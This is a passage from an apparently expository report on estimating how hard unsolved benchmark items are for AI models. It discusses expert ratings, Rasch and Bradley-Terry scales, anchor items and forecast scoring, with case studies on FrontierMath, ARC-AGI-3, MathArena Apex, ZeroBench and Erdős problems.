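| 7 | USAMO and IMO, Chen's 5 to 15 (five tested) | Models solved each at least once |
| 8 | USAMO and IMO, Chen's 20 to 35 (four) | Companies reported a solution to each |
| 9 | USAMO and IMO, Chen's 40 to 50 (two) | No model solved either |

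To enlarge the sample, Epoch AI gave the public version of Google's Deep Think ten attempts at each of two problems from the 2024 IMO, one rated 9 and the other 8. The model failed all twenty attempts.

Success therefore fell as ratings rose, which is good evidence that expert ratings help predict which problems models can solve. The zero success rate at a rating of 9 is much weaker evidence, because it rests on only three problems. If those three were a random draw from all problems rated 9, these models might still solve up to 63% of such problems, by the same 95% bound as for repeated attempts. Epoch AI names the small sample as its main limitation and says its conclusion assumes the three problems aren't very unusual.

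A different kind of system had already solved one of the three. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved a problem from the 2024 IMO that Chen rates 40. Chen's table lists it as Problem 6, which Deep Think failed ten times. AlphaProof failed Problem 5, which Chen rates only 35. Its set-up was very different from Deep Think's, because experts first had to translate the 2024 problems into a formal language and the computation took two to three days (Google DeepMind, 2025).

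The second problem, Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, concerns a 2025 × 2025 grid and has a rating of 50. Only six of about 600 contestants solved it, according to *Vibe Reasoning* (2025). In that study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro found the answer, 2112, and a proof, but a person guided the models and combined their work. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports that a system called SU-01, working without such guidance, still failed the problem in May 2026 but got full marks on the other five. These tests leave out the third problem, from the 2025 USAMO, so they don't show whether models can now solve it. Since solutions to old contest problems are public, a new success on any of the three could come from memory.

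The IMO usually places its hardest problems third and sixth. At the 2026 contest, the system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) scored full marks on the other four problems and one point on each of these two. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate test of five models on the same six problems. Claude Fable 5 completed all six, while weaker models failed Problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs with agent software. A second frontier model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

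Here the organisers' order matched what the weaker models could solve. It did not match SU-01's results at the 2026 USAMO, where the model solved Problems 3 and 6 but not Problem 2, a position normally given to a problem of medium difficulty. An expert ordering can therefore be right about most problems but wrong about the unsolved one the designer cares about.

### FrontierMath tiers and o3-mini

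o3-mini's solve rates appeared to differ much less between FrontierMath's tiers in OpenAI's test than in Epoch AI's. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that the model, at high reasoning effort, solved over 32% of the problems on its first attempt, including over 28% of those in Tier 3, then the hardest tier. If Tier 3 held a quarter of the problems, the model solved about 33% of the others, which would make Tier 3 only about 0.25 units harder than the rest on the Rasch scale. Epoch AI measured 11% overall at high effort. It compared tiers at medium effort and found that the model did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3.

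OpenAI and Epoch AI in effect tested different solvers. OpenAI prompted the model to use Python and let it reason for far longer than the public version could, and the model often caught its own mistakes in those long runs. The problems also differed, because Epoch AI used the full collection.

More computing time could plausibly shrink the gap between tiers. Experts might put a problem in Tier 3 because it combines advanced theory with a long calculation. The model may already be able to apply the theory, and with Python and enough time it can finish the calculation, but a problem that needs a new idea would stay hard. If a tier mixes the two kinds, its average difficulty will depend heavily on the set-up, though we can't tell from overall percentages whether this happened.

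Expert comparisons between whole collections can also mislead. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers looked at some of FrontierMath's research-level problems before its launch. Besiroglu and colleagues quote him as saying that they were outside his area, that he had no idea how to solve them, and that they seemed to be at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems. Yet o3-mini solved some FrontierMath problems at a time when, as Epoch AI recalls, no model did well on the 2025 USAMO, a contest about as hard as the IMO. Gowers may have been right about the difficulty for people, but the order was different for models, probably because FrontierMath answers are numbers or other objects that a program can check, while an olympiad requires a complete proof, in which a single gap can lose most of the marks.

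### Puzzles that people missed

*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) directly compares human and model failures on Dutch word puzzles. In each puzzle, three clues describe different meanings of one word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a legal profession all point to *advocaat*. Van Noord and Voors took candidate puzzles from Wikipedia with a program, then selected and rewrote them by hand. They gave 200 puzzles to native speakers and collected three answers to each. The native speakers weren't experts, and they tried to solve the puzzles rather than rate their difficulty.

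All three people missed 43 of the 200 puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, was right on 72.5% of its attempts at those 43. The table shows accuracy by the number of people who solved the puzzle.

| Model | None (43 puzzles) | One (47) | Two (53) | Three (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

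Three people failing a puzzle is weak evidence that people can't solve it. The solvers answered correctly 54% of the time, so even if all 200 puzzles had been equally hard, three independent solvers would all have missed about 19 of them by chance. But Sol's success rate on the 43 puzzles that all three solvers missed was still well above the human average on the whole set. Van Noord and Voors inspected the puzzles that Sol solved and people didn't, and found no single cause for the difference. They suggest that the model is better than people at producing and checking possible answers.

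Human results still helped to order the puzzles. On the Rasch scale, the gap between puzzles that nobody solved and those that everyone solved was about 2.1 units for GPT-4.1 and 2.0 for Sol. These figures are approximate because they were converted from group averages. Puzzles that people found hard were still relatively hard for the stronger model. Familiar answer words also made puzzles easier for both people and models. So if people fail item 12 and solve item 57, item 12 is probably harder for models too, but the human failures don't show whether a given model can solve it.

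### From human effort to model effort

Companies and evaluators often use the time people need to solve a problem as a measure of its difficulty for AI. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes an OpenAI statement that orders four benchmarks by how long top humans take per problem: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K (school word problems), 1 minute for the MATH benchmark, 10 minutes for the AIME and 100 minutes for the IMO. OpenAI presents these as stages of its models' progress. METR bases its time horizons on a fitted relationship between how long tasks take people and how often models succeed at them.

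To apply this argument to the thirty items, an expert would first have to know how long people would take to solve them. If someone has solved an item, the designer can check the estimate. If nobody has, the time already spent gives only a lower limit, much as a solver's failures do. That limit is low if only a few people have worked on the problem, even if it is fifty years old. For a generated item, the expert has to guess the whole time from the text.

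The time would also have to depend more on the item than on the person. Chen cites the olympiad author Arthur Engel, who observed that a problem can go from impossible to trivial if a student has practised on a related one. Similarly, the Erdős problem from the Chinese selection test looked like an open research problem except to people who knew the test, who saw it as an exam exercise. A model's training data may include a related problem even if no expert on the panel has seen it.

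Even an accurate estimate of how long an item takes people might not predict its difficulty for models, because people and models have trouble with different steps. Chen rates Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO 5, the lowest of the six problems. It is about covering a triangle of points with lines, and people can see from a drawing that one line must run along a side, which reduces the problem to a small case. None of the public models that MathArena tested after the contest solved it, yet one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved Problem 3, which Chen rates 25. The experimental models that won gold solved Problem 1, but they replaced the one-sentence observation with paragraphs of algebra. Long casework, by contrast, takes people hours but may take a program seconds.

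Finally, the link between human time and difficulty for models would have to hold for items that no model has solved. OpenAI's four benchmarks differ by a factor of ten in human time from one to the next, and a crude measure can correctly order groups that far apart. But a designer usually needs to know whether item 12 is harder than item 57 when an expert estimates "a few days" for both. Errors in the estimate, the expert's own training and differences between people and models can easily outweigh any real difference in time between two such items. Human time is therefore a reasonable guide to which batch of items will remain unsolved longer, but a poor one for ranking items within a batch.

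### What experts can recognise

An expert can often explain why an item is hard, which may be more useful than the rating. A number theorist might notice that an equation has no solution because its two sides can't leave the same remainder when divided by some number. An expert can also recognise that a twenty-page derivation is routine, or that every known method fails at the same step. Such explanations help separate items that a model could probably solve by finding and combining existing methods from those that require it to invent a new one.

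Whether a problem needs new techniques matters for forecasts. Thomas Bloom, one of Epoch AI's editors, writes that AI's progress on research mathematics has so far used existing ideas, often in unexpected ways. The editors tried to choose problems that are probably outside the range of current techniques. Bloom adds that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty until somebody found a short proof. He also mentions the recent counterexample to the unit distance conjecture in combinatorics, which used deep results from class field theory, a branch of number theory. A specialist in combinatorics might well have said that no existing method would settle the conjecture. Asking experts from two or three fields would reduce the risk of such mistakes, but not remove it.

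Experts can also read the solvers' failed attempts for information that a pass rate of zero doesn't include. After the USAMO in March 2025, a writer for Epoch AI judged from such attempts that models like o3-mini had much of what they needed to solve one problem that Chen rates 30, and that minor improvements would probably be enough. Deep Think had solved it by May. One correct forecast is slight evidence, but the method suits unsolved items well because experts judge what an attempt lacks instead of how hard the item looks.

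Whoever reads those attempts has to be able to tell a minor gap from a fatal one. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, two separate model-based evaluations credited proofs of Problems 3 and 6, but the official human graders gave each proof one point. A designer relying on those evaluations would have concluded that the system had solved both problems or come very close.

The designer can test a panel of experts before trusting it. Suppose only the strongest solver succeeded on fifteen of the solved items. The designer mixes these with the thirty unsolved ones, hides the results, and asks each expert which method a solution would use, whether that method already exists, and how often the strongest solver would succeed. The designer then compares the answers for the fifteen with the actual pass rates. Generated items are particularly useful for this test because the experts can't judge them by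 a problem's fame, author or place in an exam.

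## Whether one scale can serve present and future models

A difficulty rating made today is useful next year only if the items keep their order, and roughly their spacing, when new solvers attempt them. The Rasch model assumes that they do. For any solver, the log odds of success on item 57 minus the log odds on item 12 are

(θ − b₅₇) − (θ − b₁₂) = b₁₂ − b₅₇

The solver's ability cancels when two items are compared, so the gap in difficulty between them is the same for weak and strong models. If item 12 is two units harder than item 57 for today's models, it must also be two units harder for every later model, whatever that model has learned to do.

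### How a new skill can reverse the order

Suppose again that item 12 needs routine casework and item 57 needs an unusual idea, and that their difficulties are 6 and 4 for solvers without a code tool. The tool raises a solver's log odds of solving item 12 by 5 units and does not change them for item 57.

| Solver | Ability | Code tool | Chance on item 12 | Chance on item 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
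| A | 4 | No | 12% | 50% |
| B | 3 | Yes | 88% | 27% |

Item 12 is harder for solver A and item 57 is harder for solver B, so no single difficulty order fits both. Given B's 27% on item 57, the Rasch model would predict that B scores less than 5% on item 12. Test specialists call this differential item functioning, which means that solvers of equal ability have different chances of solving an item because they belong to different groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looks for it between language versions of the same benchmarks.

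Results from today's solvers can't rule out such a reversal, because the Rasch model may fit all the results perfectly if none of the designer's eight solvers has a code tool.

A tool that helped equally on every item would not disturb a shared difficulty scale, because it would only raise the solver's ability. Ge and colleagues found something close to this for coding agents. They modelled each agent's ability as the sum of one value for its language model and another for its scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, this predicted results for held-out combinations of model and scaffold with an AUC of 0.930, compared with 0.852 using only each task's success rate and 0.949 for a fit that included the held-out results. They warn that adding the two values may stop working as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds. The scaffolds they studied also did broadly similar jobs on human-written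 tasks, so a tool that replaces a whole skill would be a harder test of the additive model.

### Models that succeed on different items

In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A fine-tuned version of the small model Phi-3-mini answered 3,253 items correctly, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered 3,239. Their totals differ by only 14, but exactly one of the two models was right on 2,158 items.

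Chance could produce a larger number than that, so it is not strong evidence against a single scale. Two solvers that each had an independent 56% chance of solving every item would disagree on about 2,830 items. The differences between tasks are better evidence. Phi was right on 92.0% of the items about adjective order and 21.6% of those about geometric shapes, which puts the two tasks about 3.7 units apart. The DeepSeek model scored 56.0% and 55.6%, so it found them about equally hard.

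Some reversals have little to do with reasoning. On a yes-or-no task called Web of Lies, the model BgGPT was right on all 122 items whose answer is "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose answer is "No". Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, had the opposite results. Luo and colleagues trace part of the disagreement between models to how evaluators present and score the answer options. Items that ask for a number or a proof are less susceptible to this, so the difficulty order of the designer's items may be more stable than that of items with answer options.

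Luo and colleagues also tested whether the disagreement is regular enough to predict. They gave every model and every item a position on a map and lowered the log odds of success by the distance between them:

log odds of success = model's ability + item's easiness − distance

They compared this with a version that had no map but let each model do better or worse depending on the task and the correct answer. Adding the map to that version raised the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to withheld results from 70.2% to 71.7%. The gain is small, but it appeared in all ten tests. All the withheld results came from models and items already in the data, so it's unknown how well the map would predict a new model's results.

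### Agreement within and between generations

Difficulty rankings agree more across models in other collections. *RealFin* (2026) reports that classes of finance questions fall in nearly the same order of difficulty for ten models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. But the designer has to rank single items, and averaging over a class hides most of the variation between them.

*RELIC* (2025) is closer to the designer's case because a program generates its items. In each item, the model must decide whether a string follows the rules of an artificial grammar. Even among items of similar length, the same ones were hard for most models. The exceptions were GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, probably because they were biased towards answering that strings follow the rules.

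Agreement among models of the same period doesn't show that the order of difficulty will last. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, compared models from before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview. METR's data seem to show a change, since success on the longest tasks hardly rose before that date and then climbed quickly. Meng and colleagues asked how much of this change a Rasch model would produce if difficulties stayed fixed and a single ability kept rising. The table gives the yearly rise in success rates, in percentage points.

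| Time a person needs | Before | After | After, as the Rasch model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

A rise in a single ability is enough to shift the fastest progress to longer tasks. When an item is far above a solver's ability, improvement barely changes the chance of success, but the effect is much larger once the solver's ability is close to the item's difficulty. On an item of difficulty 5, going from ability 0 to 1 raises the chance of success from 0.7% to 1.8%, while going from 4 to 5 raises it from 27% to 50%.

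However, the fit is far from exact. Performance improved much less than predicted on most short tasks and more than predicted on the longest ones, as would happen if long tasks were becoming easier relative to short ones. Newer models also usually ran in newer scaffolds, and METR's data can't separate the effects of the two.

LiveCodeBench avoids the second problem because models write each program directly, without a scaffold. Its tasks come from human programming contests and are labelled easy, medium or hard. Meng and colleagues estimated the abilities of 66 models from the easy and medium tasks alone, then checked how well those estimates predicted results on the 350 hard ones. The newer models did better than predicted by about 0.40 units, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%.

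The size of this effect depends on how sharply hard problems discriminate between strong and weak models. The figure of 0.40 assumes that hard problems discriminate exactly as sharply as other problems. The effect would be 0.74 at the slightly lower discrimination that Meng and colleagues estimated from the data, and it would disappear if hard problems discriminated about a fifth more sharply than the rest. Much of the effect also comes from OpenAI's models. Without them, the estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.15 (both before a small correction for bias).

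A shift of 0.4 units between groups of items is fairly reassuring for a designer, because it would reverse the order only of items that were already close in difficulty. But the shift may keep growing. When Meng and colleagues modeled a steady trend instead of two periods, hard problems became easier by about one unit a year relative to the others. They also compared whole groups of human-written problems, so their results don't show whether individual problems within the hard group kept their order.

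### One dimension or several

A single scale reproduces most of the pattern in METR's data and needs little information, since each new solver adds only one number to estimate. A designer with eight solvers couldn't reliably estimate several abilities for each.

The case against a single scale is strongest for unsolved items, which may be unsolved because they require something that today's models lack. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, gives the example of two researchers who both measure "mathematical ability", one with addition and subtraction and the other with multiplication and division. Their results may contradict each other. Similarly, the ability estimated from the designer's 70 solved items is whatever those items required, and the other 30 may require something else.

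A single scale also assumes that, for a solver of known ability, success on one item gives no further information about its chance on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when two items depend on a further shared factor. If ten of the thirty unsolved items need the same missing skill, the first model to acquire it may solve all ten at once, even if the items' ratings span several units.

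A reasonable compromise is to group the unsolved items by what they seem to need, such as long calculation, a rare fact or a new idea, and to trust the difficulty order within each group more than the order of items from different groups. The designer can test the grouping on solved items by fitting their difficulties separately for different kinds of solver, such as those with and without a code tool. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* flags an item as unstable if its difficulty rank varies widely between languages, and the same calculation works for different kinds of solver.

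### Anchor items

Even if one scale is good enough, the available ratings start out on different scales. A judge's pairwise comparisons give Bradley-Terry scores, an expert may give a tier or a number of hours, and a regression gives Rasch units. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) computes difficulty in bits from the items alone. This number can't change when new models are released, but only solvers' results can show how well it predicts success.

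Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point or unit, and Ballon and colleagues note that all the scores adjust whenever a new problem joins the set. To convert them, the designer adds *anchor items*, which are solved items of known difficulty on the Rasch scale. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of 0.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the judge's comparisons give them scores of −0.6, 0.2 and 0.6. All three lie on the line

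difficulty = 2 + 2.5 × score

If item 12 scores 0.8 and item 57 scores 1.2, their difficulties are 4 and 5. If a longer run of comparisons doubled every score, the slope would halve and the converted difficulties would stay the same.

Real anchors will scatter around the line, so the designer needs many more than three. Both converted values also lie beyond the hardest anchor, where the designer can only assume the line holds. The anchors must also stay equally difficult over time. If their solutions leak into training data, new models will appear stronger than they are, and any item those models still fail will appear harder than it is.

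Difficulty tiers and labels need the same treatment, because their order may not match models' scores. On *AraLingBench* (2025), an Arabic test with human-assigned difficulty labels, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 73.1% on the hard questions and 50.0% on the medium ones.

### Converting human time into difficulty

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, linked fitted difficulty to the time people need. They pooled many models' results on METR's tasks, SWE-bench Verified and three other collections, which cover machine learning, office work and computer security. About half of the possible results were available. They fitted a difficulty and a discrimination for every task, then compared the difficulties of METR's tasks with measured human times:

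log(human time) = slope × difficulty + constant

The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much time, so doubling the time corresponds to about 0.85 units of difficulty.

The high figure is partly due to METR's wide range of tasks, which runs from single operations on a computer to research projects. On the security challenges, the line explained only 45% of the variation in how long the first human solvers took, although 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimated these times from the task descriptions. They ranked the challenges roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. Anchors could correct a constant error of that kind.

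Suppose today's best solver has an even chance on a two-hour task, and an expert thinks item 12 would take a specialist 64 hours. That is five doublings of time, which the line converts to 4.3 units of difficulty. But Liu and colleagues fitted the line to predict time from difficulty, and the designer needs to predict difficulty from time. Because the fit is imperfect, the best estimate in that direction is only 81% as large, or 3.4 units.

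The units also differ from Rasch units. When a task's difficulty is one unit above the solver's ability, the chance of success is 2% at the discrimination reported for METR's tasks and 25% at the discrimination reported for the office tasks. To combine the result with other ratings, a designer has to refit the line using solved items on the Rasch scale.

The line is also untested on unsolved tasks. Liu and colleagues left out every security challenge that no model had solved, because its fitted difficulty would be unreliable. They did extend the line over time, and found that the task length at which the best models succeed half the time doubled about every six months, reaching roughly two hours for the best models of 2025. At that pace, solvers gain about 1.7 units a year, so in about two years the best solver would have an even chance of solving an item 3.4 units above the current best.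 That forecast depends on both the pace and the line holding for tasks longer than any in the fit.

### Combining ratings whose errors overlap

When two ratings are on the same scale, the designer can average them and give more weight to the more precise one. Suppose a rubric puts item 12 at 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a panel of experts puts it at 5.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. If their errors are independent, each rating gets a weight of one over its squared standard deviation:

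(3.0/1.5² + 5.0/1.0²) / (1/1.5² + 1/1.0²) = 4.4

The standard deviation of the combined rating is 0.83, lower than that of either rating alone.

If the errors have a correlation ρ, and the standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, the first rating's share of the total weight becomes

(s₂² − ρs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

With a correlation of 0.6, the rubric's weight drops from 31% to 7%. The combined rating is then 4.9 with a standard deviation of 1.0, so the rubric adds almost nothing. A designer who wrongly assumed independence would report 4.4 ± 0.83, but the true standard deviation of that average is 1.04, which is slightly worse than if the designer had ignored the rubric.

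Adding judges doesn't remove an error they share. If ten judges make independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1.5, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.47. If their errors are correlated at 0.6, the standard deviation is 1.2, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 1.16.

Model judgements, rubric grades and expert labels are likely to share errors because all three usually depend on what a reader can see in the item's text. If an item has a hidden shortcut, all three may miss it. Wang and colleagues found that exam questions of different difficulty levels were mixed together in embedding space, which suggests that the meaning of the text isn't enough to determine difficulty. A language model often assigns the rubric grades too, and language models have learned from experts' writing which topics count as hard. Extrapolation from easier variants uses solvers'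 results instead, so its errors probably overlap less with theirs.

The designer can estimate the overlap from the solved items by subtracting each item's fitted difficulty from its two ratings and correlating the differences. The overlap may be larger among unsolved items, where every method has to extrapolate.

### Updating after the first success

The combined rating then serves as the prior for the item's difficulty. Suppose a new solver of ability 3 solves item 12 on its only attempt. The most probable difficulty drops from 4.9 to 4.1, ignoring the earlier failures, which matter little if the item is this far above the old solvers. If the designer had wrongly assumed independent errors, the estimate would drop only from 4.4 to 3.9, because the success counts for too little when the prior is too narrow.

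The same success is also evidence about item 57, which no model has solved yet. If the same methods rated both items with equal precision, and their errors on the two items have a correlation of 0.5, the rating of item 57 should drop by about half as much, or 0.4 units.

Ge and colleagues used a similar procedure to estimate the abilities of new agents. They started from the predicted ability of each combination of model and scaffold and updated it after every task. Before the first task, the average error was 0.79 units. With an uninformative prior and randomly chosen tasks, it took about ten tasks to reach the same error. After about 40 tasks, the choice of prior no longer mattered much. An estimate of an agent's ability is easier to correct than an estimate of an unsolved item's difficulty, because an agent succeeds on some tasks and fails on others from the start.

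## How ratings have fared when stronger models arrived

A difficulty rating for an unsolved item is a forecast that the next model's results can confirm or refute. Models have now solved many items that looked out of reach a year or two ago, but few of those items had ratings that anyone could check.

### Designing the test

Before the next model exists, the designer should record each item's estimated difficulty, the uncertainty of that estimate and the chance that the model will solve the item. Ratings made afterwards are weak evidence, because a problem looks easier to people who have seen its solution.

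The uncertainty changes the forecast. If item 12 has a difficulty of 5 and the next model has an ability of 3, the chance of success is 12%, but a designer who reports that figure is treating both ratings as exact. If the difficulty has a standard deviation of 2 units, averaging over its possible values gives about 22%. If the model's ability is just as uncertain, the chance is about 27%.

The forecast also has to fix the tools, the spending limit and the number of attempts, because all three change the chance of success.

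Results should include the items that stay unsolved. Suppose the designer gives each of the thirty items a 20% chance of being solved and the model solves six. The forecast was exactly right, but anyone who looks only at those six will think the designer was wrong to call them unlikely. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes Terence Tao's complaint about reports of AI in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The unsolved items also provide most of the information about the order of difficulty. The six solved items and the 24 unsolved ones form 144 pairs in which one item turned out to be easier than the other, while the solved items form only 15 pairs among themselves.

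The usual score for probabilities is the mean squared error, also called the Brier score. Each item counts as 1 if the model solves it and 0 if not, and the score is the average squared difference between that number and the forecast. Suppose the designer gives ten items a 20% chance each and the model solves six. The score is

(6 × 0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.40

Lower scores are better. The designer's forecasts scored worse than a forecast of 50% for every item, which would have scored 0.25.

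That score combines order and probability, so the designer needs a separate score for order. Suppose a model later solves six of ten items. One forecaster gives each of those six a 30% chance of being solved and each of the other four a 5% chance. The order is perfect, but the mean squared error is 0.295. A second forecaster gives all ten a 60% chance and scores 0.24, which is better even though these forecasts don't rank the items. A designer choosing which items to keep would learn more from the first forecaster. The share of correctly ordered pairs reflects this, at 100% for the first forecaster and no better than chance for the second.

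### Easier items or stronger models

When a new model unexpectedly solves an item, the item may have been easier than its rating, or models may have improved faster than the designer expected. In the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the success alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Suppose a designer forecasts that a model will solve 20% of a set of items, and it solves 60%. The forecast put the items' difficulty 1.4 logits above the model's ability, but the result puts it 0.4 logits below. The 1.8-logit error could be in the difficulties, in the expected ability, or in both.

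Anchor items, whose difficulties are already known, can separate errors in the ratings from errors in the forecast of progress because they measure the new model's ability independently. Suppose they show that the model is 2.5 units stronger than expected. Correcting for this raises the first forecaster's figures from 30% and 5% to 84% and 39%, and the mean squared error drops from 0.295 to 0.08. The mistake was therefore in the forecast of progress, not the ratings. If the anchors had shown the expected ability, the ratings would have been at fault. To make this check possible, the designer should record difficulties and expected abilities separately, not only the resulting probabilities.

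The method fails when progress is very fast, because a model that solves every anchor has no finite ability estimate, just as an unsolved item has no finite difficulty estimate. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the MathArena project, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on two recent school competitions and concludes that they no longer separate the best models. If all the anchors are that easy, a designer can tell that the new model is strong but cannot estimate its ability precisely.

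An error in expected progress also affects every item at once. Because the same model attempted all ten items, a single underestimate of its ability could explain all six successes, and the results are closer to one observation about progress than to ten. If the outcomes were independent and each had a 20% chance of success, a model would solve six or more only 0.6% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence against the ratings because the outcomes are not independent.

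The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* also finds that tests that were supposed to last for years saturate within months. If experts' forecasts of progress are generally too low, a designer who adopts them will expect items to stay unsolved longer than they do, even if the designer ranks the items correctly by difficulty.

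Many expert forecasts are too vague to score. Before FrontierMath launched in 2024, Tao looked at some of its research-level problems. Besiroglu and colleagues quote his view that, in the near term, solving them without a real specialist would basically take someone like a graduate student working with an AI model and algebra software. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 50% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of Tier 4. We can't tell whether that contradicts Tao, because he gave neither a date for "near term" nor a probability.

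### What happened to sets that began near zero

Later results are available for four sets of items on which models first scored at or near zero. People wrote or designed all of these items.

| Set | First result | Later best result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% | 97.6% | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% | 62.7% | Under 6 months |
| MathArena Apex | 0% | 80% | About 9 months |
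| ZeroBench | 0% | 19% in at least one of five attempts, 6% in all five | 1 year |

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). GPT-5 Pro then raised the record to 13%, one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

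The first and last figures come from different versions of the set, but the corrections explain little of the rise. They left 31 of the 50 problems unchanged, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Astra missed at most about one problem, so it must have solved nearly all of those 31.

If the problems were all equally difficult, going from 5% to 97.6% would take a gain of about 6.6 units on the Rasch scale, and more if their difficulties varied. A designer who had rated each problem correctly to within a unit or two in July 2025, but expected models to gain only three units, would have badly underestimated what models could solve 14 months later. For forecasts this far ahead, the assumed rate of progress can matter more than the ratings.

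ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments whose rules a player has to discover. People can solve every environment. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives 0.50% as the best model score at the March 2026 release. The Foundation's later reports give scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

Astra's 62.7% comes from the Foundation's standard harness, or scaffold. On the same day it scored 99.9% in a second harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. That gap was larger than Astra's lead over Opus 5. So a March forecast that the best score would pass 90% by September would have been right only with the second harness.

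Apex and ZeroBench are closest to the designer's thirty items, because both contain only items that every tested model had failed. For Apex, the MathArena team searched major school competitions held in 2025 and kept 12 problems that no leading model had solved by August. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the best score on Apex had reached 80% by spring 2026. ZeroBench has 100 questions about images, and all 20 models tested at its release failed every question on the first attempt. A year later, after 26 more models had been tested, the best model answered 19% of the questions correctly at least once in five attempts.

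The two sets therefore started with the same score, but their later scores differed widely. Some of Apex's rise could come from the competition solutions being public, and developers may have worked harder on mathematics than on vision. A simpler explanation may be that the items require different skills. ZeroBench reports that most failures came from miscounting objects or missing details, and *Beyond Benchmarks* also finds that models have more trouble with images than with much harder text problems. An expert who rated the items by their difficulty for people might have expected models to count objects long before they solved olympiad problems. Grouping the items by the skill they needed would at least have given a designer a reason to forecast the two sets separately.

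The MathArena team made a second set, the Apex Shortlist, from 48 problems that at least one tested model had failed. Its best score is now 94%, compared with 80% for Apex. Apex is still the harder set, as the 2025 results implied. The gap is roughly 1.4 units, although the sets are too small and too close to saturation for a precise comparison. This result supports using older solvers' pass rates where they exist, but it doesn't help rank the 12 Apex problems against each other.

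### Which problems fell first

Epoch AI's Erdős set comes closer to a planned test. In August 2026 the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems of Paul Erdős, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones. Five models then had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

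Even this count depends on the budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used an older model's prices, and Astra's attempts could in fact cost over $500 per problem. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but they excluded it because the disproof cost $405. Further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups brought Astra's total to five. The table shows how often it succeeded and how Bloom describes the solutions.

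| Problem | Successful attempts | Cheapest success | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 | Elementary disproof |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 | Elementary and fairly short proofs |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 | Counterexample built with linear algebra |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | Surprisingly short and elegant proof |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | The most difficult of the five |

Astra also made 172 failed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, two to five at each. A set that an expert had chosen for its difficulty therefore contained two problems that Astra solved every time and dozens that it never solved. Bloom had judged only that the problems were "hard enough" and had not ranked them. The attempts differed in budget and set-up, so the success rates are only a rough guide.

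The length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, has a short proof, yet Astra found it in only one of three attempts. Bloom had written in advance that solutions would probably need important new ideas, but that some problems might have surprisingly simple solutions. Old problems were solved too, including Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest open problem that Erdős posed.

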